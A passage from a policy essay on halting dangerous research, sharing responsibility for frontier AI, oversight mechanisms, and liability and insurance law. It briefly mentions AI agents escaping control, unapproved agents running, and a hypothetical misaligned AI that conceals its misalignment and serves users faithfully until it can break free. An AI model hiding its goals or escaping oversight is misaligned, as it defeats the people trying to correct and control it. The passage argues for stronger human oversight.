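Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a team should treat other teams' restraint as evidence that a project is dangerous. Suppose the ten teams are also 90% likely to recognise a safe project as safe, and that safe and dangerous projects are equally common. If one team thinks the project is safe and learns that the other nine disagree, the odds are about 43 million to one that it is dangerous. Real odds would be far less extreme, because experts read the same papers and share the same blind spots. A team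 also has to know why the others held back, since they may have lacked money or interest rather than judged the project dangerous.

The teams could also vote. If at least six of the ten had to approve a project, the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. Giving every team a veto would make that mistake even rarer, but a single overcautious team could then block a safe project, and the chance that at least one would do so is again 65%. Under the six-vote rule, the chance of blocking a safe project is about 1 in 600. The rarity of both mistakes under this rule is the best argument for making such decisions collectively, although a vote achieves nothing if the losing side can go ahead anyway.

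Voluntary restraint can fail if even one group refuses to take part, as happened in 1939. Leo Szilard asked physicists in several countries not to publish measurements that would help show whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway, and within days two German scientists had written to their war office about a possible new explosive.

The unilateralist's curse does not explain every failure. He Jiankui wanted to be first, and an AI company may proceed because it expects to profit, not because it has misjudged the danger. Bostrom and colleagues' remedies help people who would stop if they knew they were wrong, but someone who doesn't care has to be restrained in another way.

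### What the lasting halts had in common

| Halt | Who could break it | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Trained molecular biologists | 7 months | Agreement on safeguards |
| Bird flu, voluntary | A few flu laboratories | 1 year | The researchers declared it over |
| Virus research, US funding | Anyone with other money | 38 months | A new review system |
| Edited babies | Well-equipped fertility laboratories | Less than 3 years | He Jiankui broke it |
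| Mirror-image bacteria | Nobody yet | 2 years so far | Still in force |
| AI pause pledges | The company that made each one | 9 to 29 months at three companies | The companies rewrote them |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI resumed work |
| Release of Mythos | Anthropic | About 4 months | Anthropic added safeguards |

The halts in gene splicing and bird flu research covered a narrow set of experiments, so most scientists in the field could keep working. The people best able to do the experiments had asked for the halts themselves, and they expected to resume once they had better rules. The longest completed halt, the American funding pause, also relied on control of the money. The warning about mirror life shares several of these features and has the large advantage that nobody has to give up something they can already do.

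These cases are far too few to support a rule. The useful features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The list is also biased towards famous halts. Scientists may have quietly abandoned many dangerous ideas, and someone may have secretly broken a halt that seemed to hold. The halt on gene-edited babies is the hardest to fit to any rule, because it also had a narrow scope and the support of leading scientists, including two who had signed the gene-splicing letter, yet it failed because one person ignored it.

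The cases suggest that a voluntary halt can gain useful months, and sometimes years, if the people involved use the time to set up safeguards or rules that outlast it. The biologists of 1974 used their seven months to agree on safeguards that a funder could enforce. The flu researchers paused for a year and resumed before the United States had finished its rules. AI companies have used their pauses to improve their own safeguards, which is worthwhile, but none of those pauses has produced a rule that binds their competitors.

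Martin Rees predicted in 2006 that voluntary halts would become harder as research grew larger, more international and more commercial. He has been most clearly right about commerce. Berg had similarly doubted in 2004 that another Asilomar could settle disputes involving financial stakes or deep moral disagreements. The AI pledges failed once keeping them might have meant falling behind competitors. The size and international spread of research seem to matter less, at least when few people can do the work, since flu researchers in several countries kept their pause for a year.

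Mirror life looks like an exception to Rees's prediction, but perhaps only because the technology is at an early stage. Mirror-image proteins could make valuable drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror ribosome might be the cheapest way to make long ones. If a company came close to building a mirror ribosome, scientists would have to decide whether to extend the halt to a commercial product.

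## Who is responsible when many people build the thing?

Most of the experiments that biologists have halted needed only a handful of scientists to call them off. By contrast, thousands of people build a frontier AI system, investors fund it and governments permit it, and each of them can plausibly say that someone else is responsible for stopping it.

### Four meanings of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show how many meanings "responsible" has. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the captain is responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, gets drunk every night, and is responsible for the loss of the ship. He says the winter storms were responsible, but a court finds him responsible for the deaths.

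Four meanings of "responsible" matter most for dangerous technologies. People can be responsible because they caused a harm, had a duty to prevent it, have to answer for a decision, or deserve blame. A storm can cause a wreck without deserving blame. A lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer without having caused the danger. A minister may have to explain a department's mistake to parliament without having done anything wrong. A drunken captain who happens to reach port safely deserves blame even though he has harmed nobody.

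People easily confuse different meanings of "responsible", such as being to blame for a problem and having a duty to help fix it. An AI researcher who says "I am not to blame for the race" may be right, but may still have a duty to help end it.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Companies have the same problem.

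Suppose an AI company sells a system that helps biologists plan experiments. A data engineer keeps papers about viruses in the training data because removing them would make the system worse at vaccine research. A tester finds that the system gives novices little help in making a pathogen, but notes that she tested it without laboratory software. Her manager shortens the report to one page and leaves out the note. A product team then connects the system to laboratory software, believing the tests covered this. Another engineer makes the misuse alarm less sensitive because nearly all its alerts are false. The chief executive reads the one-page report and approves the release, and a customer uses the system to make a deadly virus.

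Each step has an ordinary reason behind it, and the person taking it might only double a small risk. But if the chance of such a disaster starts at 1 in 10,000, five such steps raise it to about 1 in 300.

| Person | Helped cause the harm? | Had a duty to prevent it? | Should answer for | Deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | Yes | A limited one | Keeping the papers | Probably not |
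| Tester | Hardly | Yes, and largely met it | The limits of the tests | No |
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Cutting the note | Yes, if its importance was clear |
| Product team | Yes | Yes | Not asking what the tests covered | Some |
| Alarm engineer | Yes | Yes | The less sensitive alarm | Little, if the company refused to hire more people to check alarms |
| Chief executive | Yes | Yes, for the whole system | The release, and how warnings reach the top | Yes, if warnings had no reliable way up |

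Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether ignorance or pressure excused them. He opposed holding the person at the top responsible for everything, because that person may have had no way of knowing and everyone below would escape responsibility. He also opposed holding everyone in the organisation equally responsible, because that would treat the tester who wrote the warning like the manager who removed it.

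Even after that exercise, the blame in this example looks small compared with the harm. A company can cause a catastrophe without employing anyone very wicked, so finding culprits afterwards is poor protection. Thompson's later work gave more weight to the duty to design organisations in advance so that such failures are less likely.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

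The experts considered 24 risks, from toxic content and fraud to AI-built weapons and systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. On average they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%, or 12% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions. A million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

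The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, which the study treated as one group, on most risks. People affected by AI systems received a median of 2 or 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

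This is good evidence of what specialists expect, and it counts against any company that wants its users to look after themselves. It is much weaker evidence of who ought to act. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, which more data would not settle. Their definition also combined obligation, ability and causal influence in a single rating. A 5 for governments could therefore mean that they ought to act, can act, or contribute to the harm through their failures, but not that they deserve blame.

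The experts had also chosen to work on AI risk, which may make them more worried than their colleagues. Of those who named an employer, only 9 worked for a frontier AI company and 12 for a government, so most assigned the main duties to somebody else.

The rating scale lets developers and governments both be "primarily responsible". This is realistic, but each may wait for the other to act. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share a responsibility that nobody holds it. They also fear that developers and governments could weaken at the same time, because competition gives a company reason both to cut corners and to lobby for weaker rules.

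### Operators and regulators

Nuclear safety principles make the operator mainly responsible for safety and give the state a separate duty to regulate. If the regulator approves a bad design, it has failed at its own job, but the operator still has to answer for the design. Two parties can therefore each have a full duty that the other's failure does not reduce.

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster resulted from collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. In the English edition of its report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traced the fundamental causes to Japanese culture and suggested that other Japanese people in the same jobs might have done no better. The political scientist Gerald Curtis called this a cop-out, because nobody has to take responsibility if culture explains what everyone did. Kurokawa was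 partly right, since replacing a few managers would not have made the regulator independent. But somebody had a duty to make it independent, and blaming culture makes it harder to identify who.

In frontier AI, many people are in a position like a nuclear operator's, but in most places nobody has a nuclear regulator's powers. It is therefore more important to ask who else could take on the main duty.

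### The individual researcher

Researchers are often the first to see a problem, and no company can build frontier AI without them. If enough of them refused to do the work, it would stop. The ordinary duty not to be reckless, which Heather Douglas describes, also applies to each of them, whatever their employer decides.

A single researcher has much less power. Most researchers see only part of a system, and someone else can usually take over their work. An employee can refuse a task, warn managers, resign or take evidence to outsiders. If they refuse, a colleague may do the task instead, and a warning helps only if somebody with power listens. An employee who resigns stops contributing to the work but also loses access to information about it.

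Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned the public on 8 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

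Whistleblowers usually expose a hidden defect, but Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, though he expected competition to make it cut corners. His post had over 150 million views within days. Fortune (2026) criticized such warnings for leaving the public anxious and unsure what to do. Warnings are much more useful, though harder to write, when they specify who should act and how.

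Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two of Coxon's senior colleagues, Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone but stayed at the company. Marks said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes these replies as more shocking than Coxon's resignation.

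The shock is understandable, but staying can be defensible. Hubinger works on making AI safe, and leaving that work to someone less worried might not reduce the danger. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organisation loses its best critics when the people who care most about its faults leave, and that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining might leave. An employee who stays to exert influence should therefore decide in advance what would make them go. Otherwise they can always find another reason to stay, as many of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues did at Los Alamos.

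After studying the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision, the philosopher Richard De George proposed conditions in the early 1980s for when an employee may or must give evidence to outsiders. He thought whistleblowing was permissible if a product threatened serious harm and the employee had already told a superior and tried every internal channel. It became a duty only if the employee also had documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public would prevent the harm.

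These conditions protect employers from careless accusations, and employees from a duty to ruin their careers for nothing. They are too strict for a technology that could kill people everywhere, because convincing documents may not exist until it is too late to prevent the harm. An employee should need much less evidence to tell a regulator in confidence than to tell a newspaper.

Companies can also make it very expensive for employees to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which called for an end to such agreements and for anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent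 experts. It would be unreasonable to place the main duty on employees while their employers can punish them for carrying it out.

### Executives, boards and funders

Executives and directors are the strongest candidates to bear the main duty. They can stop a project, demand any information the company has, and decide whether staff who object keep their jobs. They also gain a great deal if the project succeeds. In the biology example, only the chief executive could have changed every step that went wrong.

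Executives' best defence is that they cannot slow their rivals. That may excuse some of the speed, but it does not excuse an executive who lets a test continue after its containment has failed, or who never finds out what the company's tests left out, since competition does not prevent an executive from asking.

Boards are supposed to keep executives in check, but their legal powers may not be enough to do it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The episode also suggests that employees have great power when they act together, though in this case they used it to reinstate the chief executive.

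Funders can act before a dangerous system exists by attaching conditions to their money, as the National Institutes of Health did with gene splicing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, argues that pension funds and asset managers have similar leverage over AI companies. These funds also own shares in the banks, insurers and manufacturers that use AI, so spreading their investments cannot protect them from a widespread failure. The paper suggests that the funds ask each company who can stop a dangerous project, publish which companies answer, and vote their shares accordingly.

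Investors know far less than executives, however, and a fund that sells its shares in protest passes them to a buyer who may care less. When thousands of funds own a company, the many-hands problem also arises among its owners. Suppliers of computing power may be better placed to stop a dangerous project, since they could refuse to run it, although the experts in the Delphi study gave them relatively little responsibility. Funders should refuse to pay for reckless work, but they cannot be the main safeguard because they depend too much on what companies tell them.

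### The Royal Society letter

A professional academy has expertise, a public reputation and no need to sell AI. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were fellows or foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and asking the Society to declare an emergency (Times Higher Education, *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, 2026). Коваленко (2026), in *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, adds that they wanted the Society to use its authority to press this view on the government and the media.

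The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states that none of its 42 signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Green (2026) explained that this mattered because many people suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to promote their products. Mathematicians, he wrote, had watched AI overtake them in their own field and could judge for themselves how fast it was advancing. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

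Another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. On 29 October, about 300 people filled the Society's London headquarters for a conference on mathematics in the age of AI, and 700 more joined online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted that a conference was what the signatories had in mind.

Mathematicians are well placed to judge how quickly AI has learned mathematics, but that does not make them experts on whether it will escape control, as some of them admit. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how worried to be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, accepts that a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more than mathematicians can. Gowers still thinks their help is worthwhile,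 because cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save more than eight million lives on average.

In 2023 Britain's four national academies promised expert help in spotting and responding to AI risks (The British Academy, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*). They can do this job well, by telling a government that a danger is credible and embarrassing it if it does nothing, but they cannot enter a company's laboratory or switch off a model.

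### The state and the public

Only a state can do those things to a company that refuses. It can also bind every company in its territory at once, so a company loses much of its excuse for continuing because a rival would. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), a declaration by former heads of government, Nobel laureates and AI experts, bases its case on a government's first responsibility, which is to protect its citizens. An elected government also has a better claim than any company to decide what risks those citizens should run.

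But states may want the technology as badly as companies do, and they often rely on companies to explain it. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Regulators also may not use all the powers they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. And no state can inspect a laboratory in another country without permission.

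The public has the most to lose, and its votes and purchases support both governments and companies. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in a harmful system share a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame for it. Her argument gives people a good reason to vote and campaign, but it does not justify giving the public the main duty, because most people cannot see what happens inside the companies and future generations cannot vote.

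The nuclear division of duties therefore seems right for frontier AI too. A company's leaders should have the main duty to prevent harm, because they know the most and can act soonest, and no one else's duties reduce theirs. The state should have a separate duty to check them and stop them if necessary. Researchers, funders, academies and voters also have duties, which become more demanding when company leaders or the state fail.

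### "Who Can Say No?"

Duties achieve little unless particular people can carry them out. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that people control a technology only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, and are accountable if they fail to do so. They found no AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything. Governments sometimes can. The US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, but it did so through an emergency order rather than routine supervision.

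They first propose that every important decision have a named owner, including early ones such as which incidents to treat as minor. Before anyone acts, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether it could still undo the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that names the owner but not the objectors, so that junior staff could speak freely. In the biology example, the tester's note would have been in the record before the release.

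AI agents would need owners too, because an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. Each agent would have a stated purpose, only the permissions it needed, and an expiry date. In one survey, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running. The survey was done for a firm that sells control tools, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the figure as rough.

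The supervisor would work inside the company, like the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit, but would also have the power to stop actions such as starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none could punish its own supervisor by withholding money. A disagreement would go to a senior manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

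Companies would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and its reviewers need six months to check each one. In two years it builds six models, but the reviewers can check at most four. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready. The company should therefore state in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step. Before and during the July escape, OpenAI was similarly slow to work out what its agents were doing.

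These times are only a warning sign, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality and companies will have an incentive to count building time from a later start. But a company could immediately publish both times and who owns each decision without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. Giving an outsider the power to stop work would require a contract, and that power would last only if it were written into law.

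The case for these proposals rests mainly on analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older examples of people checking or stopping others, including football referees, bank supervisors and the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to halt the production line. They chose the examples as illustrations, so the list cannot show how often such arrangements fail, and they concede that the old mechanisms are "principles, not proof". Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, which gives them a stake in the idea.

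### Does naming one person create a scapegoat?

If a company responds to the problem of many hands by naming a single owner, it could blame that person after a disaster and change nothing else. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The named owner of a fast-moving AI agent could easily end up in that position.

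Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that naming an owner is meant to keep responsibility for a decision from getting lost in a committee, not to make one person guilty of everything. The record would also show what everyone else contributed. Reviewers would judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than whether the decision turned out well. Owners could defend taking a reasonable risk that turned out badly, but not ignoring a warning without giving a reason.

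In the biology example, this would work well if the tester's note reached the record. Reviewers would find that the manager had cut it from the report, and would then ask why the chief executive had approved the release without looking at the original. If the manager controlled what went into the record, the same system would make a scapegoat of the chief executive, who would have signed for a risk that nobody had disclosed. Testers and objectors must therefore be able to write in the record themselves.

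The owner also needs the authority to refuse approval. A junior employee who signs off because the launch date is fixed takes the blame for a decision they didn't make. The company should name the owner before the work begins, choose someone senior enough to delay it, and let that person refuse the role. If an agent acts too fast for anyone to intervene, whoever allowed it to run that way should answer for what it does.

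Even a fair system can make people too cautious, or cautious about the wrong things. Surgeons who worry about their published death rates may turn away the sickest patients, and an AI executive might choose whatever is easiest to defend, such as copying a rival's safeguards. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that judging the process instead of the outcome reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

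The threat of a later review is not credible for the worst disasters, because nobody would be left to conduct it. The named owner therefore has to answer for near misses and ignored warnings, while people can still act on the answers.

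## What does the law require, and who pays if it goes wrong?

Even when a company names an owner for every decision, outsiders may still bear the loss if something goes wrong. Legislators and regulators can protect them by setting rules that developers must follow before anyone is hurt, and courts can make a developer pay afterwards. The prospect of lawsuits also gives a company a reason to be careful in advance, without a regulator having to work out which precautions are best. But that incentive is limited by what the company can pay, and the worst failures of these technologies would cost far more than any company has.

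### Negligence and strict liability

In most negligence cases, an injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The American judge Learned Hand turned reasonable care into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. On this formula, people are negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

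*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a $1 million alarm would have removed a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, leaving it out was negligent, because the expected loss was $5 million.

The formula is hard to apply to frontier AI because people disagree about *P*. The injured person also has to identify what the developer should have done differently. If a system escapes control because nobody yet knows how to align it, the developer may not have done anything careless. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the two main gaps in current American law are that victims must prove negligence and that courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

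Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. An activity usually qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training a frontier model might qualify, since only a few companies do it and several of them say it could be catastrophic. But a court might decide that AI is too widely used to count as uncommon.

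Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to demand, and to ask whether the project is worth doing, since the developer will have to pay for any harm that still occurs. The EU is moving partway toward strict liability for software. From 9 December 2026, its new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, so an injured consumer has to prove that it was defective but not that its maker was careless.

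### A $50 trillion disaster

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to run a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $50 trillion. The expected loss to the world is

0.001 × $50 trillion = $50 billion.

The company can't lose more than it has, so even under strict liability its own expected loss is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

A safety measure that cost $5 billion and halved the risk would save the world $25 billion on average but save the company only $500 million. A company concerned only with profit would not buy it. It would also have no financial reason to make the disaster smaller, since a $5 trillion disaster would still bankrupt it. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof."

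Strict liability can work worse than negligence here. Suppose the safety measure cost $800 million. Under strict liability, the company would still refuse it, because the measure would save it only $500 million. Under negligence, a company that takes all reasonable precautions owes nothing, so buying the measure would save it the whole $1 billion. But this works only if a court would know to require that measure, which is in doubt for AI. The company would not spend $5 billion under either rule.

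If a disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to hear the case, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the developer no reason to prevent the disaster beyond the wish to stay alive.

### Nuclear power's bargain

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor and an accident could cost far more. In 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised another $500 million from the government and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

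Congress has since replaced most of the government's money with industry money. An operator must now buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large commercial reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not guaranteed any.

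The act also makes the operator's insurance pay claims, even if a supplier caused the accident. After a serious accident, operators have to give up most of their legal defences, which comes close to strict liability. In many other countries, treaties make the operator alone legally liable, so victims don't have to work out which of many companies was at fault.

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the public against losses above it. Those losses could be large. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and off-site clean-up after Fukushima at about ¥13.5 trillion, then around $120 billion, or more than seven times the American fund. Estimates of the cap's value to operators vary widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Others later found a mistake in the calculation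 and arrived at about a tenth of that. Defenders reply that a guaranteed $16 billion is worth more to victims than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt utility.

Both sides have a point, but the complaint is much stronger for AI. A $16 billion fund would cover 0.03% of a $50 trillion disaster, so a cap at that level would mostly protect the developers. The shared fund is the better part of the scheme to copy. Because every operator pays for the others' accidents, each has a reason to worry about the least careful one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI companies that owed money for one another's disasters might also want to check their rivals' safeguards, although they would first have to let rivals see their own.

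### Damages for a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have been far worse, courts should make its developer pay additional punitive damages for the larger risk. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil argues that no other form of liability can make developers bear the risk of a catastrophe, because nobody could enforce a judgment after one.

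In its simplest form, the calculation divides the expected loss from the catastrophe by the chance of a near miss that reaches court. If *q* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *p* the chance of the near miss, the damages are

*D* = *qL*/*p*.

In the example of the trillion-dollar company, *qL* is $50 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the damages are $500 billion. The company could pay this, and its expected bill would be $50 billion, the same as the expected loss to the world. It would then be willing to spend $5 billion to halve the chance of disaster. But if the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the damages would have to be $5 trillion. The company could pay only a fifth of that, so its expected bill would drop to $10 billion.

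Weil accepts that the scheme would work badly if developers expect few near misses. This is a serious limitation because the most dangerous systems may produce the fewest near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* contrasts a system that reveals its misalignment while working for a drug company with one more aware of its situation. The second system might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to break free, and then no court would hear about its misalignment in time.

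A developer could also avoid the damages by preventing the small accidents without reducing the large danger. It might, for example, train a system not to do the particular things that have led to lawsuits. Weil would therefore give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are linked. The damages should be high if the precautions that prevent the small harm would also make the catastrophe less likely, and low if they wouldn't. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to judge a relationship that AI researchers dispute.

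American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in 2007 that a jury may not use them to punish a company for harming people outside the case. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $500 billion would be 50,000 times the compensation. Courts may take potential harm into account, but they have usually considered only potential harm to the person suing.

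The award would also depend on *q*, and expert forecasts of an AI catastrophe differ so much that one jury could award eight times as much as another on equally credible evidence. This disagreement is a better reason to have a specialist court or a fixed schedule set the amounts than to set them at zero, which is roughly what happens now.

Liability cannot address some dangers even if courts set damages correctly. In another article for LawAI, Weil notes that courts could not fairly make a laboratory pay for harm that its rivals cause after it pushes them to speed up. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk at Harvard and Weil's support for compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities. Insurance would help with the payment problem if insurers were willing to sell it.

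### What insurers will cover

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. In January 2026, a firm that writes standard policy wording for American insurers began offering them ready-made exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers have started selling AI cover, mostly for losses from ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong answer. The *Financial Times* also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the paper's sources said the figure was much lower.

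Insurers can handle large losses if those losses are unrelated, because premiums from the many customers who have no losses pay for the few who do. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. A catastrophe would be worse still, because all the property and casualty insurers in the United States together hold roughly $1 trillion beyond what they expect to pay out, a fiftieth of the loss in the example.

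For smaller harms, insurers could be useful inspectors. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company examined boilers before insuring them, which gave owners a financial reason to maintain them. But unlike with boilers, there is no record of catastrophic AI failures to learn from, so legislators cannot leave the choice of precautions entirely to insurers.

### What binds AI developers in December 2026

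Four laws now bind the largest AI developers or soon will. Three are American state laws with nearly the same definitions. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of their duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The fourth, the European Union's AI Act, has a lower threshold of 10^25, above which regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk".

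| Law | Main duties | Deadline to report a serious incident | Largest fine | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, the European Commission, within the EU |
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report publicly on each new model | 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
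| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Register with the state; from 2028, follow a published framework and have a yearly independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | No |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could do these things, how it reduces the danger, and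 how it manages models that only its own staff use. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

SB 53's most important effect is to make frontier safety frameworks enforceable. A company can be fined if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, and the law bars it from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. But the company still writes the framework, and it can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis describes a version with yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law lacks, and a later California Legislature analysis records a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

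New York's law went through a similar change. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law follows California's much more closely, but it creates a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can write further rules. Unlike the other two states, New York gives whistleblowers no special protection.

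Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks on developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

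From January 2027, the Illinois law also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles a licence, but the form covers mainly names, addresses and owners, and nobody assesses the model before accepting the form. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $365,000 plus the unpaid fees.

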